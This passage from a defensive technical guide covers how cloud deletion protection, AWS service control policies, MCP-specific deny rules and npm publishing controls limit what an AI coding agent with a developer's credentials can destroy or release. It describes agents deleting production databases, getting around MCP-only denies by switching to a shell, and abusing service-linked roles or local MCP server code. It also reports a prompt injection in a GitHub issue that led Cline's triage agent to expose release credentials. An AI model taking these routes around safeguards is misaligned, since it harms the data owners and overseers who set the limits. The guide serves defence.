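The same page says that even unlocked policies block deletion, but Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* says they "don't provide delete protection". An administrator can delete an unlocked policy anyway, so a team worried about an administrator's credential should assume that unlocked policies don't protect against deletion.

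Object Lock covers files in S3 but not RDS snapshots. For those, AWS has a separate service, AWS Backup, which stores backups of databases and other resources in vaults. An administrator can lock a vault in governance or compliance mode, which differ in much the same way as Object Lock's two modes. A compliance lock starts with a grace period of at least three days, during which the administrator can remove it. After that, the lock is permanent and nobody can delete a backup in the vault until the backup's retention period ends.

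### A copy in another account

Many backups are stored in the same cloud account as the data, where one credential can often delete both. On Google Cloud, deleting a project also deletes its Cloud SQL instances, even those with deletion protection, and makes its soft-deleted files unrecoverable. A team that kept all its data and backups in that project would lose both.

A credential from one AWS account has no rights in another unless the second account grants them. If the team copies its backups to an account that no developer's everyday credential can enter, an agent on a developer's laptop can't delete the copies, however broad its rights in production. The copying job needs permission to add backups there, but not to remove them. S3 can also copy files to another account, and the copies keep the original files' Object Lock settings.

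Keeping backups in a separate account doesn't isolate them from the agent if the developer's laptop also has a signed-in profile for that account, because the agent can use that profile. A compliance lock on the copies protects them in this case. The separate account protects them from mistakes that affect all of production at once, so it makes sense to use both.

### One database and one bucket in four configurations

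An online shop runs a production database on RDS and keeps customers' photographs in an S3 bucket. Its team could have set them up in one of four ways:

- **Script defaults.** A script created everything. Deletion protection is off, RDS keeps automated backups for seven days, and the bucket has no versioning.
- **Flags only.** Deletion protection and versioning are on, but the team has turned automated backups off to save money.
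- **Copies alongside.** Deletion protection is off. RDS keeps automated backups for seven days, and a job takes a manual snapshot in the same account at 2:00 every night. Each photograph has a 30-day event hold in governance mode.
- **Copies elsewhere.** Deletion protection is on and RDS keeps automated backups for seven days. A job copies the database at 2:00 every night to a vault in another account, under a compliance lock. Each photograph has a 30-day event hold in compliance mode.

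An agent with an administrator's role in the production account might make one of three calls at 17:00. It might delete the database instance with no final snapshot and the other options at their defaults, send DROP TABLE for the orders table, or send an ordinary delete request for a photograph. The table shows what the team still has or can restore in each case.

| Configuration | After deleting the instance | After DROP TABLE | After deleting a photograph |
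|---|---|---|---|
| Script defaults | Nothing, unless AWS Support can recover it | The orders, to shortly before the command | Nothing |
| Flags only | Everything, because AWS refuses the call | Every table except the orders | The photograph's earlier version |
| Copies alongside | The database as it was at 2:00 | The orders, to shortly before the command | The photograph's locked version |
| Copies elsewhere | Everything, because AWS refuses the call | The orders, to shortly before the command | The photograph's locked version |

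With the script defaults, the team can undo DROP TABLE but probably not the deletion of the instance, because the automated backups are deleted with it. With flags only, the reverse is true. A team that checks only whether deletion protection is on would rate the second configuration higher, although it protects less against a bad migration.

The nightly snapshot leaves a gap of 15 hours, so if the shop takes 400 orders an hour, "copies alongside" loses 6,000 orders when the agent deletes the instance. All the restores also work only if somebody notices the loss in time. If nobody notices for eight days that the orders table is gone, the automated backups no longer go back far enough to restore it.

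The last two configurations differ more if the agent makes more than one call. Suppose it concludes that the whole environment is left over from a test and sends every deletion its role permits. With copies alongside, it can delete the instance and the manual snapshots, then use the bypass to delete the photographs, leaving nothing. With copies elsewhere, it can turn off deletion protection and delete the instance with its automated backups, but it can't delete the 2:00 copy in the other account. The photographs also survive for at least 30 days after the agent releases their holds. The shop still loses 6,000 orders and some hours of trading, but it can reopen.

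### What the settings cost

Keeping deleted data costs money. Google has charged its normal storage prices for soft-deleted files since September 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*. If a job writes one terabyte of temporary files every day and deletes them the same evening, a seven-day delay means the customer pays for about seven terabytes of deleted files at any time. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies on Google's cloud, announced that it would turn soft delete off on its buckets, calling the feature unnecessary on its platform and an extra cost to customers. On AWS, a customer who sets a lock to end too late must keep paying for the data until that date.

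Deletion protection also slows down work that depends on deleting things. Teams often build a complete copy of their system for a test and delete it an hour later, and protection adds a step each time. In Azure, a delete lock can stop a machine-learning cluster from removing idle machines, which adds to the bill. A lock on the resource group where Azure keeps certain backups makes new backups fail once 18 restore points have built up.

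AWS's *Preventative controls* recommends separate accounts for production, development and testing, with strict controls in production and possibly fewer in the others. Fewer controls in development and testing, where most teardown happens, let teams delete resources quickly. Teams then have less reason to write a script that turns off deletion protection before deleting. An agent could later find such a script and run it against production.

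Locked storage is hardest to reconcile with laws that require a company to erase data. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased without undue delay. A company can delete a customer's row from the live database, but not from a backup under a compliance lock, because the lock prevents any change to the backup. Governance mode lets an authorized person delete the record, but it is a weaker lock. A short retention period limits how long the record remains, but also gives the team less time to notice a loss.

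Some companies encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when they have to erase the data, which makes every copy unreadable, including the locked ones. An agent that can delete encryption keys could make a whole database and its backups unreadable in the same way, without deleting either. AWS therefore waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key it manages for a customer, and an administrator can cancel the deletion during that time.

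## Cloud organization policies that deny destructive calls

Deletion protection is set on each database separately, so a team can easily forget to turn it on for one. Cloud providers also let a company set rules above its individual accounts, which the administrators of those accounts can't override. On AWS, a company groups its accounts into an organization. The management account controls the organization, and the rest are member accounts. The company can sort its accounts into organizational units, such as production and testing. It can attach a policy to a single account, a unit or the organization's root, which contains every account.

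One policy on the production unit can therefore protect every production database, including those that a developer or an agent creates later.

### How AWS evaluates a request

Of the three policies described earlier, only the user's own policy, called an identity policy, grants permissions. A service control policy (SCP) limits what the users and roles in a member account can do, and a resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone can do to the account's resources.

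AWS (2025) describes the order in which it applies these policies to a request:

1. AWS looks in every applicable policy for a statement that denies the request. If it finds one, it refuses the request.
2. It checks that any applicable RCPs allow the request.
3. It checks that the SCPs allow the request.
4. If the resource has its own policy, AWS checks whether that policy grants the caller access, which can be enough to accept the request.
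5. Otherwise, the caller's identity policies must allow the request, as must any permission boundary or session policy (an extra restriction that a program can set when it takes on a role).

AWS applies an explicit deny in a service control policy (SCP) before it considers what the account's administrator has allowed. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, the deny applies even to a user with the AdministratorAccess policy, which allows every action on every resource. It also restricts the member account's root user.

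A missing permission is a weaker protection than an explicit deny. A bucket policy that names a user in the same account can let that user delete files even if the user's permission boundary doesn't include that right. An explicit deny would still block the deletion. AWS's *Identity Guide* recommends explicit denies for most SCPs, because a broad allow can override a narrower one. AWS attaches an SCP called FullAWSAccess throughout the organization by default, so a company only has to add the denies it wants.

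SCPs matter more than RCPs for an agent on an employee's laptop because AWS intends RCPs mainly for callers from outside the organization. If a contractor's own AWS account has access to a company's bucket, the company's SCPs don't apply to the contractor or to an agent using the contractor's credential, but an RCP on the bucket does. RCPs cover only some services. AWS added DynamoDB in February 2026 (AWS, 2026), but RDS still had no support in August, according to *AWS RCP Support by Service*, a page by the security vendor Native.

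### A policy for production accounts

The online shop in the previous section could attach this SCP to its production accounts:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "DenyDeletion",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "rds:DeleteDB*",
        "dynamodb:DeleteTable",
        "dynamodb:DeleteBackup",
        "backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint",
        "s3:BypassGovernanceRetention",
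        "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
        "cloudtrail:StopLogging"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotLike": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/recovery"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ProtectRecoveryRole",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:CreateRole",
        "iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/recovery"
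    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement denies the listed calls to everyone except a role named "recovery". The asterisk in `rds:DeleteDB*` covers database instances, clusters, snapshots and retained automated backups. Denying the S3 bypass permission prevents ordinary administrators from lifting a governance-mode lock. The last two actions protect CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs calls. A program can stop a trail without deleting it, so the policy has to deny both calls.

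The second statement is necessary because the exemption depends only on the role's name. Without that statement, an agent with an administrator's role could create a role called "recovery" in an account that lacks one, or change who may use an existing one. The shop must therefore create the role before it attaches the policy. It should also let only a few people use the role, preferably from machines where no agent runs.

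### Three requests

At 17:00, an agent on Ana's laptop decides that the production database is left over from a test. It uses Ana's administrator role in the production account to call DeleteDBInstance. AWS refuses the call in the first step because the deny applies to every caller except the recovery role. The refusal holds even though Ana's identity policy allows everything and nobody switched on deletion protection for this database. The agent can't delete the manual snapshots either. In the "copies alongside" configuration, the deny now protects the database, its snapshots and the locked photographs, all of which the agent could previously have deleted.

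The next day, Ben needs to remove a damaged copy of the database, so he signs in with the recovery role and sends the same call. The deny doesn't apply to him, no RCP covers RDS, and FullAWSAccess lets the request through the SCP check. AWS then checks the recovery role's identity policy for permission. If the shop forgot to grant it, AWS refuses Ben too, because exempting a role from a deny doesn't grant it any permissions. If the permission is there, the call goes ahead unless deletion protection is on.

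In the third case, the agent finds the database password in a project file and sends `DROP TABLE orders`. Neither the SCP nor deletion protection can stop this command, so the orders are deleted. The policy still helps, because it prevents the agent from deleting the snapshots that the shop will use to restore the orders.

If Ana's agent sends the first request in a test account, AWS accepts it, because the policy covers only production. This lets developers delete test databases without asking for an exemption.

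### Gaps in service control policies

SCPs have no effect on users or roles in the management account, which is a serious limit for small companies. When a company with a single AWS account creates an organization, that account becomes the management account. If production runs there, no SCP will protect it until the company moves it to a member account. An agent with an administrator's credential for the management account can also detach policies from the other accounts, or detach all of them at once by disabling SCPs for the whole organization. Enabling SCPs again restores only FullAWSAccess, so an administrator has to reattach each custom policy.

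An RCP can partly fill this gap. According to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*, an RCP protects resources in member accounts whichever organization the caller belongs to. It should therefore restrict a management-account user's access to a production bucket in a member account, but an administrator could remove the RCP first.

SCPs also don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to do their own work. This exemption keeps companies from accidentally disabling those services, but an agent may be able to exploit it. Suppose an SCP denies the call that terminates servers. An agent could instead set the size of an auto-scaling group to zero, and the auto-scaling service would terminate the group's servers under its own service-linked role. To prevent this, the policy would also have to restrict changes to the group's size.

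An SCP can deny data-plane calls that go through AWS's own API, such as those that delete individual S3 files or DynamoDB items, but it can't stop DROP TABLE. A policy for DynamoDB would also have to deny the separate call that writes and deletes items in batches, and exempt the application, which probably deletes items every day.

The shop's SCP also leaves a less visible way to destroy backups, because it doesn't deny ModifyDBInstance. That call resizes an RDS instance, but it can also set the instance's backup retention period to zero, which deletes its automated backups. If the agent did this after dropping the orders table, the shop would have to restore from the 2:00 snapshot and would lose 15 hours of orders. Denying ModifyDBInstance completely would prevent this, but ordinary maintenance would then need the recovery role.

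In May 2026, AWS (2026) raised the maximum length of an SCP from 5,120 to 10,240 characters, and the number that a company can attach directly to one account, unit or root from five to ten. Policies that an account inherits from a higher level don't count toward its ten. The shop's policy takes about 500 characters without white space, well within the length limit. According to AWS, RCPs are still limited to 5,120 characters and five policies, one of which is always AWS's own default.

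### When a deny breaks ordinary work

Many companies create cloud resources with tools such as Terraform or AWS's CloudFormation, which read a description of the desired system and change the resources to match. Some changes can't be made to an existing database, so the tool has to replace it. By default, Terraform deletes the old database before creating the new one, so under the shop's policy AWS would refuse the deletion and the deployment would fail. CloudFormation normally creates the replacement first, so the shop could end up paying for both databases because AWS would refuse to delete the old one.

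A policy that denies delete calls may be exactly what a team wants during a deployment, because an agent can change one line in a Terraform file without realizing that the change requires deleting and replacing the production database. But the same policy also stops harmless jobs, such as a nightly script that deletes snapshots more than a month old. Wildcards make this more likely, since `rds:DeleteDB*` also matches calls that delete parameter groups, which hold database settings and no customer data. Listing each action separately would avoid this but make the policy longer.

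Exempting the deployment system's role from the deny can let the agent get around it. If Ana's agent can merge a change to the Terraform files and the deployment system applies it automatically, the agent can delete the database through the exempt role. How hard this is depends on the branch protection described earlier. CloudFormation has a similar problem because it can act with either the caller's permissions or a separate service role. If that service role is exempt, anyone allowed to delete a CloudFormation stack (a set of resources managed together) may be able to delete the database in it. It is safer to exempt a separate recovery role that no automated system uses.

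AWS strongly recommends testing an SCP before attaching it to the root, for example by moving a few accounts at a time into an organizational unit that has the policy. AWS's *Resource control policy examples* also warns that denies can unintentionally block AWS services. Companies also have to check the action names in their policies. *Identity Guide* includes a sample policy against deletion that lists `PutBucketLifecycle`, because a lifecycle rule can delete a bucket's files automatically. But the permission for that call is `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration`, so a company that copied the sample's name would leave this route open. The same guide describes blocking S3 deletions as a temporary measure during a security incident, which suggests AWS doesn't expect most companies to leave such a broad deny in place.

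### Rules for calls through MCP servers

The shop's policy applies equally to Ana and her agent. AWS's managed MCP servers add a marker to requests, which a company can use to write a rule that applies only to the agent.

The marker consists of two condition keys, which are request attributes that a policy can test. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when the request came through any AWS-managed MCP server. `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the server, such as "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com". AWS adds the keys itself, so a caller can't forge them. An example SCP from AWS denies every action through these servers, one of which can make more than 15,000 different API calls.

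But the agent can still get around the rule by using a shell. It may do this without trying to evade anything, because switching tools after an error is a normal way to continue a task. The rule may catch many mistakes by agents that usually work through MCP, but the shop's policy is stronger because it applies to both MCP and the shell.

MCP servers that a company runs itself don't add these keys. The company can program its server to attach a tag when it assumes a role, then write policies that check for the tag. However, AWS warns that the company must trust that nobody has modified the server's code. If the server runs on Ana's laptop, her agent may be able to edit that code.

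A company can also reverse the rule so that a role works only through MCP. AWS has published two versions of such a policy for EKS, its service for running containerized applications. The first denies every EKS call that doesn't come through the EKS MCP server. This includes direct commands from a shell, because a "not equals" condition in an AWS policy also matches when the request lacks the key it tests. The second version adds a condition that limits the deny to requests from MCP servers, so it blocks EKS calls from other MCP servers but allows direct commands.

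The second version suits a role that Ana shares with her agent, because she can still use the command line. The first is better for a role that only agents use, because an agent can't get around it by switching to the shell. But the first version restricts only that role, so an agent that finds Ana's administrator profile on the same laptop can use that instead.

These conditions are easy to get wrong. AWS's *IAM Conditions*, a workshop exercise, teaches participants to block S3 deletions when `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` equals "true". According to AWS's reference for condition keys, that key contains a server's name, so the comparison should never match and the policy should block nothing. The exercise's dashboard wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it checks only that the policy mentions one of the keys. The exercise also has participants try to delete a test file, which is a much better check.

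### Google Cloud and Azure

In Google Cloud and Azure, some rules control who may make a call and others control how people may configure a resource, so a rule with "deny" in its name doesn't necessarily prevent deletion.

| Rule | What the service checks | Can it block deletion? | How a recovery administrator gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service control policy | The caller and the call | Yes, for the calls it lists | The policy exempts a role |
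| Google IAM deny policy | The caller and the permission | Yes, for permissions that Google supports in these policies | The policy exempts a user or group |
| Google organization policy | A resource's settings | Generally not | Not applicable |
| Google project lien | Requests to delete a project | Yes, but only for the whole project | Somebody removes the lien first |
| Azure Policy with the deny effect | A resource's settings | No | Not applicable |
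| Azure Policy with the denyAction effect | Requests to delete matching resources | Yes | Somebody exempts the resource |
| Azure delete lock | Requests to delete a locked resource | Yes | Somebody removes the lock first |

Google's IAM deny policies are the closest match to SCPs. A company can attach one to its whole organization, to a folder of projects or to a single project. Google checks them before the policies that grant access, so a project's owner can't cancel a deny set at a higher level. For example, a company could block everyone outside a recovery group from deleting projects. Deny policies support only some permissions, so a company has to check that they cover each kind of deletion it wants to block.

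Google's organization policies control configuration, so they can't usually stop an agent from deleting a file, but they can preserve a setting that makes the deletion reversible. One of them restricts the soft-delete periods that Cloud Storage buckets may use. If a company allows only periods of seven days or more, an agent can't set a bucket's period to zero before deleting its files.

A lien on a Google Cloud project prevents anyone from deleting the project and its databases together until somebody removes the lien. An agent can still delete the project's resources individually. A project owner normally has permission to remove the lien, so a lien protects better against a single mistaken call than against an agent that has an owner's credential and keeps trying.

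On Azure, the deny effect blocks the creation or modification of a resource that breaks a rule, such as a database without encryption. Blocking deletion requires a separate effect called denyAction, which a company can apply to many subscriptions at once through a management group. A denyAction rule can protect every database with a "production" tag, for example. The rule's author has to decide whether it also blocks deletion of a resource group that contains a protected database. If it doesn't, an agent could delete the database by deleting the group.

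An ordinary Azure Policy rule applies to a resource regardless of who makes the call, so it can't exempt a recovery role as the shop's SCP does. An administrator has to exempt the database itself, and until the exemption ends, an agent with the right permissions can delete it too. The locks covered in the previous section have the same drawback, but a team can add one to a single resource in a few seconds, without designing a policy for the whole company.

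### Limits that AWS sets by default

An SCP stops applying when an account leaves the organization. AWS's *CIRT insights*, a post by the company's incident response team, describes attackers who take over a member account and then remove it from the organization. The account loses the SCPs that prevented destructive actions, and the organization's central log stops recording its activity. AWS therefore urges every customer with an organization to deny the call these attackers use. An agent with an administrator's credential could make the same call.

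Since July 10, 2026, AWS has attached a default SCP to new organizations. According to AWS, the policy stops member accounts from leaving the organization or closing themselves. Blocking closure also removes the only way around a compliance-mode lock on S3, which is to delete the account. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese consultancy, attached the same policy manually and confirmed that AWS refused an attempt to leave.

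The default applies only to new organizations created on AWS's website, not to existing ones or those created with the command line or the API. As with deletion protection on RDS, a setup created by an agent is therefore less likely to be protected. The company can also modify or detach the policy.

AWS goes further in a new service for projects, which is available to a limited number of customers. *Managed policies for your organization* lists the policies that AWS applies to each project. One includes a statement called "BlockOrgEscape", which denies leaving the organization, accepting invitations to other organizations and closing the account. The customer can't change this policy, and it stays in place after the customer activates advanced features. A second statement protects AWS's own management roles, much as the shop's policy protects its recovery role. These are strong defaults because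 AWS applies them automatically and a project's owner can't turn them off.

But the policies contain no general ban on deleting databases or backups. They mainly preserve AWS's control over the project, so an agent with sufficient permissions could still delete the project's data. The optional spending limit could make recovery harder. As a project approaches its limit, AWS applies further policies. One of them blocks creating new databases and restoring an RDS database from a snapshot or to an earlier point in time, but does not block deletion. If an agent runs up a large bill and then deletes the database, the team may have to deal with the spending limit before it can restore the data.

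## Publish rules at package registries

The limits described so far protect data that a company keeps for itself, whereas a package registry distributes whatever a maintainer (someone with the right to publish a package) releases. Many projects accept newer compatible versions automatically, so laptops and build servers elsewhere may install a release within minutes. If the release is bad, the registry can stop distributing it, but installed copies remain and their code may already have run.

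Nx, a software build tool, has about 6 million installs a week. In August 2025 attackers kept malicious versions of it on npm for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account. At the average rate, about 140,000 installs happen in that time, although many projects pin an older version and would have been safe. Quick detection reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes how researchers detected a malicious release of a package for the Tensorlake cloud platform after about 11 minutes. The package has 12,000 downloads a week, which averages about 13 every 11 minutes.

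The company Bloom Security estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on developers' machines, usually without anyone reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026).

An agent with publishing rights could cause similar harm by mistake, such as by releasing unfinished code or a package containing a password file. Backups and delayed deletion can't recall copies that others have already downloaded, so the useful limits are those that block a release or hold it for approval.

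### What npm requires for a release

Publishing to npm requires either two-factor authentication (2FA) on the maintainer's account or a token that bypasses it, according to npm's *Configuring two-factor authentication*. If the agent on Ana's laptop runs the publish command under her npm login, npm requires the second factor, such as a touch on a security key. npm's servers enforce this requirement, so the agent can't avoid it by using another client.

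GitHub, which owns npm, tightened the rules for stored credentials after the attacks of 2025. That December it revoked all of npm's older "classic" tokens, and a login now lasts only two hours (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). Granular tokens, the remaining type, had no maximum lifetime until October 2025, when GitHub limited new tokens with write access to 90 days and set a default of seven (*Strengthening npm security*, 2025).

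Granular tokens require 2FA for publishing by default, but their owner can bypass it, which automated jobs may need. The owner can also restrict a token to certain packages or network addresses. An address restriction can stop a thief on another network, but not an agent on the developer's own machine.

| Credential on Ana's laptop | Can the agent release a new version alone? |
|---|---|
| npm login | No, npm asks for a second factor |
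| Granular write token with default settings | No, npm asks for a second factor |
| Granular token that bypasses 2FA | Yes, until npm ends this, which it plans to do in January 2027 |
| Stage-only token | No, a maintainer has to approve the version |
| GitHub token that can start the release workflow | Yes, if the workflow may publish directly |

npm's *About access tokens* warns that a stage-only token can still move distribution tags, the labels that determine which version npm installs by default. An agent with such a token could point the "latest" tag to an old version with a known security hole, and new users would install that version even though nobody had published anything.

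Since the summer of 2026, npm tokens that bypass 2FA can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change trusted publishing settings, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). An agent with such a token can still publish a bad version, but it can't use the token to give itself lasting access.

Maintainers who don't want to wait until January can set a package to "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens". However, npm says that a bypass token overrides a package's 2FA requirement and doesn't explain whether that includes this setting, so deleting the token as well is safest.

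### Trusted publishing step by step

Trusted publishing lets an automated workflow release a package without a stored npm token. npm's *Trusted publishers* describes the setup for GitHub Actions and two other services. On GitHub it works as follows:

1. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package. The maintainer can also name a GitHub environment, a group of settings that can require approval before a job runs.
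2. Something starts the workflow. In npm's sample, this is a push of any tag that begins with "v".
3. GitHub gives the workflow a signed identity token, which states where the workflow is running.
4. npm checks the signature and compares the details with the maintainer's settings.
5. If they match, npm exchanges the identity token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
6. The workflow uses this credential to publish the package or submit it for approval.

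With trusted publishing, Ana doesn't need to keep a publishing token on her laptop, where an agent could find it. But adding trusted publishing doesn't disable existing tokens, so a maintainer has to disallow tokens separately. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that npm would accept releases only from the authorized workflow, but npm's current documentation says that tokens and manual releases continue to work.

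The fourth step had a serious flaw until October 2026. npm checked the repository's name but not its permanent ID, so if a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could sometimes register the old name and publish the package. Help Net Security reported that Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages. npm now ties each configuration to the repository's permanent ID at its first successful release, and a configuration expires if it hasn't published within two days. It is unclear from GitHub's statement whether this also protects configurations that had published before the change.

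An npm package can have up to ten trusted publishing configurations, and npm accepts a release that matches any of them, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Adding a strict configuration therefore doesn't help if a looser one remains, as with GitLab's branch rules.

### Staged releases

Since May 2026, npm has also offered staged publishing, in which a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with 2FA. Submitting a version to the queue doesn't require 2FA, according to npm's *Staged publishing*. An agent or a workflow can submit a version, but neither can approve it with the workflow's identity token.

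Staging is optional. Trusted publishing configurations created since September 3, 2026 allow only staging unless the maintainer also permits direct publishing. Those created before May 20 still publish directly, so older projects have to change their setup to benefit.

npm's approval is weaker than required review on GitHub in one respect, because its documentation doesn't require the approver to be a different person. Ana can approve a version that her own agent submitted. She can also approve it from the command line with a one-time code, so an agent could ask her for the code and she might paste it in without looking at the package. A new option, which npm is introducing gradually, lets a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with a single 2FA check. This is convenient for a project with many packages, but one careless approval could then release all of them.

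npm also scans each version for malware, and the approval button stays disabled until the scan finishes. With over 30,000 packages published a day, even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily, as GitHub points out, so a person checks each detection before npm acts on it. The scan looks for malicious code, so it probably wouldn't catch an agent's honest mistake, such as a release that breaks every project using it.

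### Withdrawing a release on npm, PyPI and crates.io

npm lets maintainers unpublish a new package within 72 hours if no other package on the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. If it doesn't qualify, the maintainer can only deprecate it, which displays a warning but leaves the package available.

These conditions protect users from a maintainer who removes something they need. OpenSSF's *Package deletion policies*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, explains that deleting a package with millions of downloads does far more damage than deleting one with fifty. The conditions also limit what an agent can do when it removes old packages. npm would refuse to remove a popular package, but the agent could unpublish a small one with no dependents, and nobody can undo that.

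PyPI, the registry for Python, and crates.io, the registry for Rust, have similar rules against replacing a release:

| Registry | Can a maintainer replace a release? | Main way to withdraw a release |
|---|---|---|
| npm | No, and nobody can reuse the version number | Unpublish it if it qualifies, otherwise deprecate it |
| PyPI | No, and nobody can reuse a file's name, even after deleting the file | Delete it, or "yank" it so that installers normally skip it |
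| crates.io | No, a published version is permanent | Yank it, which stops new projects from choosing it but keeps it available to existing ones |

A rule against replacing published versions protects a project that has pinned version 1.4.2 of a package, because an agent with the maintainer's credential can't put different code under that number. But the agent can publish 1.4.3, and any project that accepts newer versions may install it. The maintainer also has to publish the fix for a bad release under a new number.

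PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023. npm and crates.io followed in July 2025, according to *How GitHub plans to secure npm after recent supply chain attacks*. PyPI also requires 2FA on every user's account but not for each upload, so a program with an upload token can publish without a second factor. Maintainers sign in to crates.io with their GitHub accounts, so an agent that can use Ana's signed-in browser may be able to create a crates.io token through her GitHub session.

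### Three attacks that used publishing tokens

Outside attackers carried out the following three attacks, so the attacks don't show how often agents misuse publishing rights. They still test the limits an agent would face, because a registry treats a stolen token the same way as one an agent inherits from a developer.

In August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in one of Nx's automated jobs to steal the npm token that its release workflow used. npm accepted this token without a second factor. Trusted publishing had been available for less than four weeks, and Nx hadn't yet adopted it.

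A 90-day limit wouldn't have helped unless the token had already expired. Trusted publishing would have removed the token, but it might not have stopped the attack, because the attackers could already run the release workflow on a branch containing their own code. npm's settings specify a repository, a workflow file and optionally an environment, but no branch. Requiring approval with 2FA would have been a much stronger barrier. Strumpflohner reports that Nx has since adopted both trusted publishing and manual approval with 2FA.

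npm removed the malicious versions and revoked all of Nx's tokens. By then, the malware had searched users' machines for sensitive data and tried to use AI command-line tools installed there, including Claude and Gemini. It uploaded what it found to public repositories through GitHub's command-line tool. It was therefore using inherited credentials much as an agent does, and npm's publish rules have no effect on a package after someone installs it.

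A later change to the npm client could have stopped the malware from starting. Version 12, released in July 2026, no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This check runs on the client, so it protects only people who have upgraded.

In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm, a self-spreading program, collected credentials from infected machines. It then logged in to npm as the affected developers and published infected versions of their other packages, according to the cyber security agency NCSC New Zealand (2025). SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) reports that GitHub removed more than 500 packages,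 though that figure may refer to versions.

At the time, tokens could remain valid indefinitely, and some could publish without a second factor. Shorter lifetimes would have left the worm fewer working tokens to steal. A developer who creates a seven-day token once every 90 days has a valid one 8% of the time, but a developer who renews a 90-day token whenever it expires always has one. Requiring a second factor for every release would have done more, because the worm could not have published with a stolen token alone.

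GitHub also blocked uploads that contained known signs of the worm. Versions of the worm have since returned, and Mishcon de Reya links the Tensorlake release of October 2026 to it. That malware could delete a victim's home directory if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token, so it would be safer to disconnect the machine before revoking anything.

In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline, a coding agent that developers can install from npm. According to the project's security advisory, the release had an added installation script that installed another agent, OpenClaw. It stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Shortly before, a security researcher had shown that hidden instructions in a GitHub issue could manipulate the AI agent that sorted Cline's issues and expose its release credentials. Cline had then replaced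 its credentials, but one publishing token remained valid.

The 90-day limit was already in force and made no difference. The planned end of direct publishing with bypass tokens would have made the attacker wait for a maintainer's approval, and npm 12 would have blocked the installation script by default. The main response came from Cline, which published a clean version, deprecated the bad one, revoked the token and moved to trusted publishing.

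### Who controls the release workflow

Under trusted publishing, anyone who can change a package's release workflow may be able to publish the package. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September 2026 attack in which an intruder used a maintainer's account to edit a workflow and release malware through it. The malicious version was the package's latest for more than 35 minutes. The security company CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm, and described every step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key". An agent with the maintainer's GitHub token could have made the same changes.

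npm also attached valid provenance to the malicious version. Provenance is a signed record of the repository and commit behind a build, and npm adds it automatically to public packages released this way from public repositories. It had helped the Nx team, who realized that the malicious versions came from elsewhere because they lacked it. But it can't show whether the code is safe. Less than two weeks before the September attack, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance.

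If a workflow can publish directly, the package is only as safe as the repository's rules for branches, tags and workflow files, and those rules can have gaps. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign that used stolen GitHub credentials and forged passing status checks to get past branch protection. It reached PHP and Go packages through automated publishing. Go has no separate upload step because its tools fetch code from the repository, so pushing a new version tag effectively publishes a release.

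Trusted publishing is still better than a stored token, because anyone who copies a token can use it from another machine. It puts the decision to release in a repository where a team can require review, and it records the commit behind each release. A team can also require approval in the GitHub environment that npm checks, or limit the workflow to staging. With staging, someone who controls the workflow can submit a malicious version but can't release it without a maintainer's second factor.

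This approval works best when the release is unexpected. A maintainer who finds an unplanned version in the queue has good reason to reject it without reading the code. But if Ana has asked her agent to prepare a release, she expects to find one there, and she could easily miss a mistake as small as the malicious code in the September attack, which was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file.

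## Limits that the developer's own credential can switch off

Most server-side limits are settings that somebody has the right to change. If the developer has that right, an agent using the developer's credential can change them too. It may then be able to lift a limit and repeat the call that the service has just refused.

The table shows what it takes to change or lift each limit described so far, using the vendors' names for permissions. Vendors don't publish figures on who has these permissions, so the third column describes what is typical in small and medium companies.

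| Limit | What it takes to change or lift it | Who usually has that | Immediate? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token scope | Signing in to GitHub as the token's owner | The developer | Yes | The owner's security log |
| GitHub branch rule or repository ruleset | Admin access, or a custom role with "edit repository rules" | The repository's creator, lead developers | Yes | The organization's audit log |
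| GitHub organization ruleset, or ban on deleting repositories | Being an organization owner | Founders | Yes | The organization's audit log |
| GitLab protected branch | Maintainer or Owner role | Lead developers | Yes | Audit events, on paid plans |
| Permissions of a database login | The right to grant permissions in the database | The database's administrator | Yes | Only if the database server logs such commands |
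| RDS deletion protection | `rds:ModifyDBInstance` | Anyone who maintains the database | Yes | CloudTrail |
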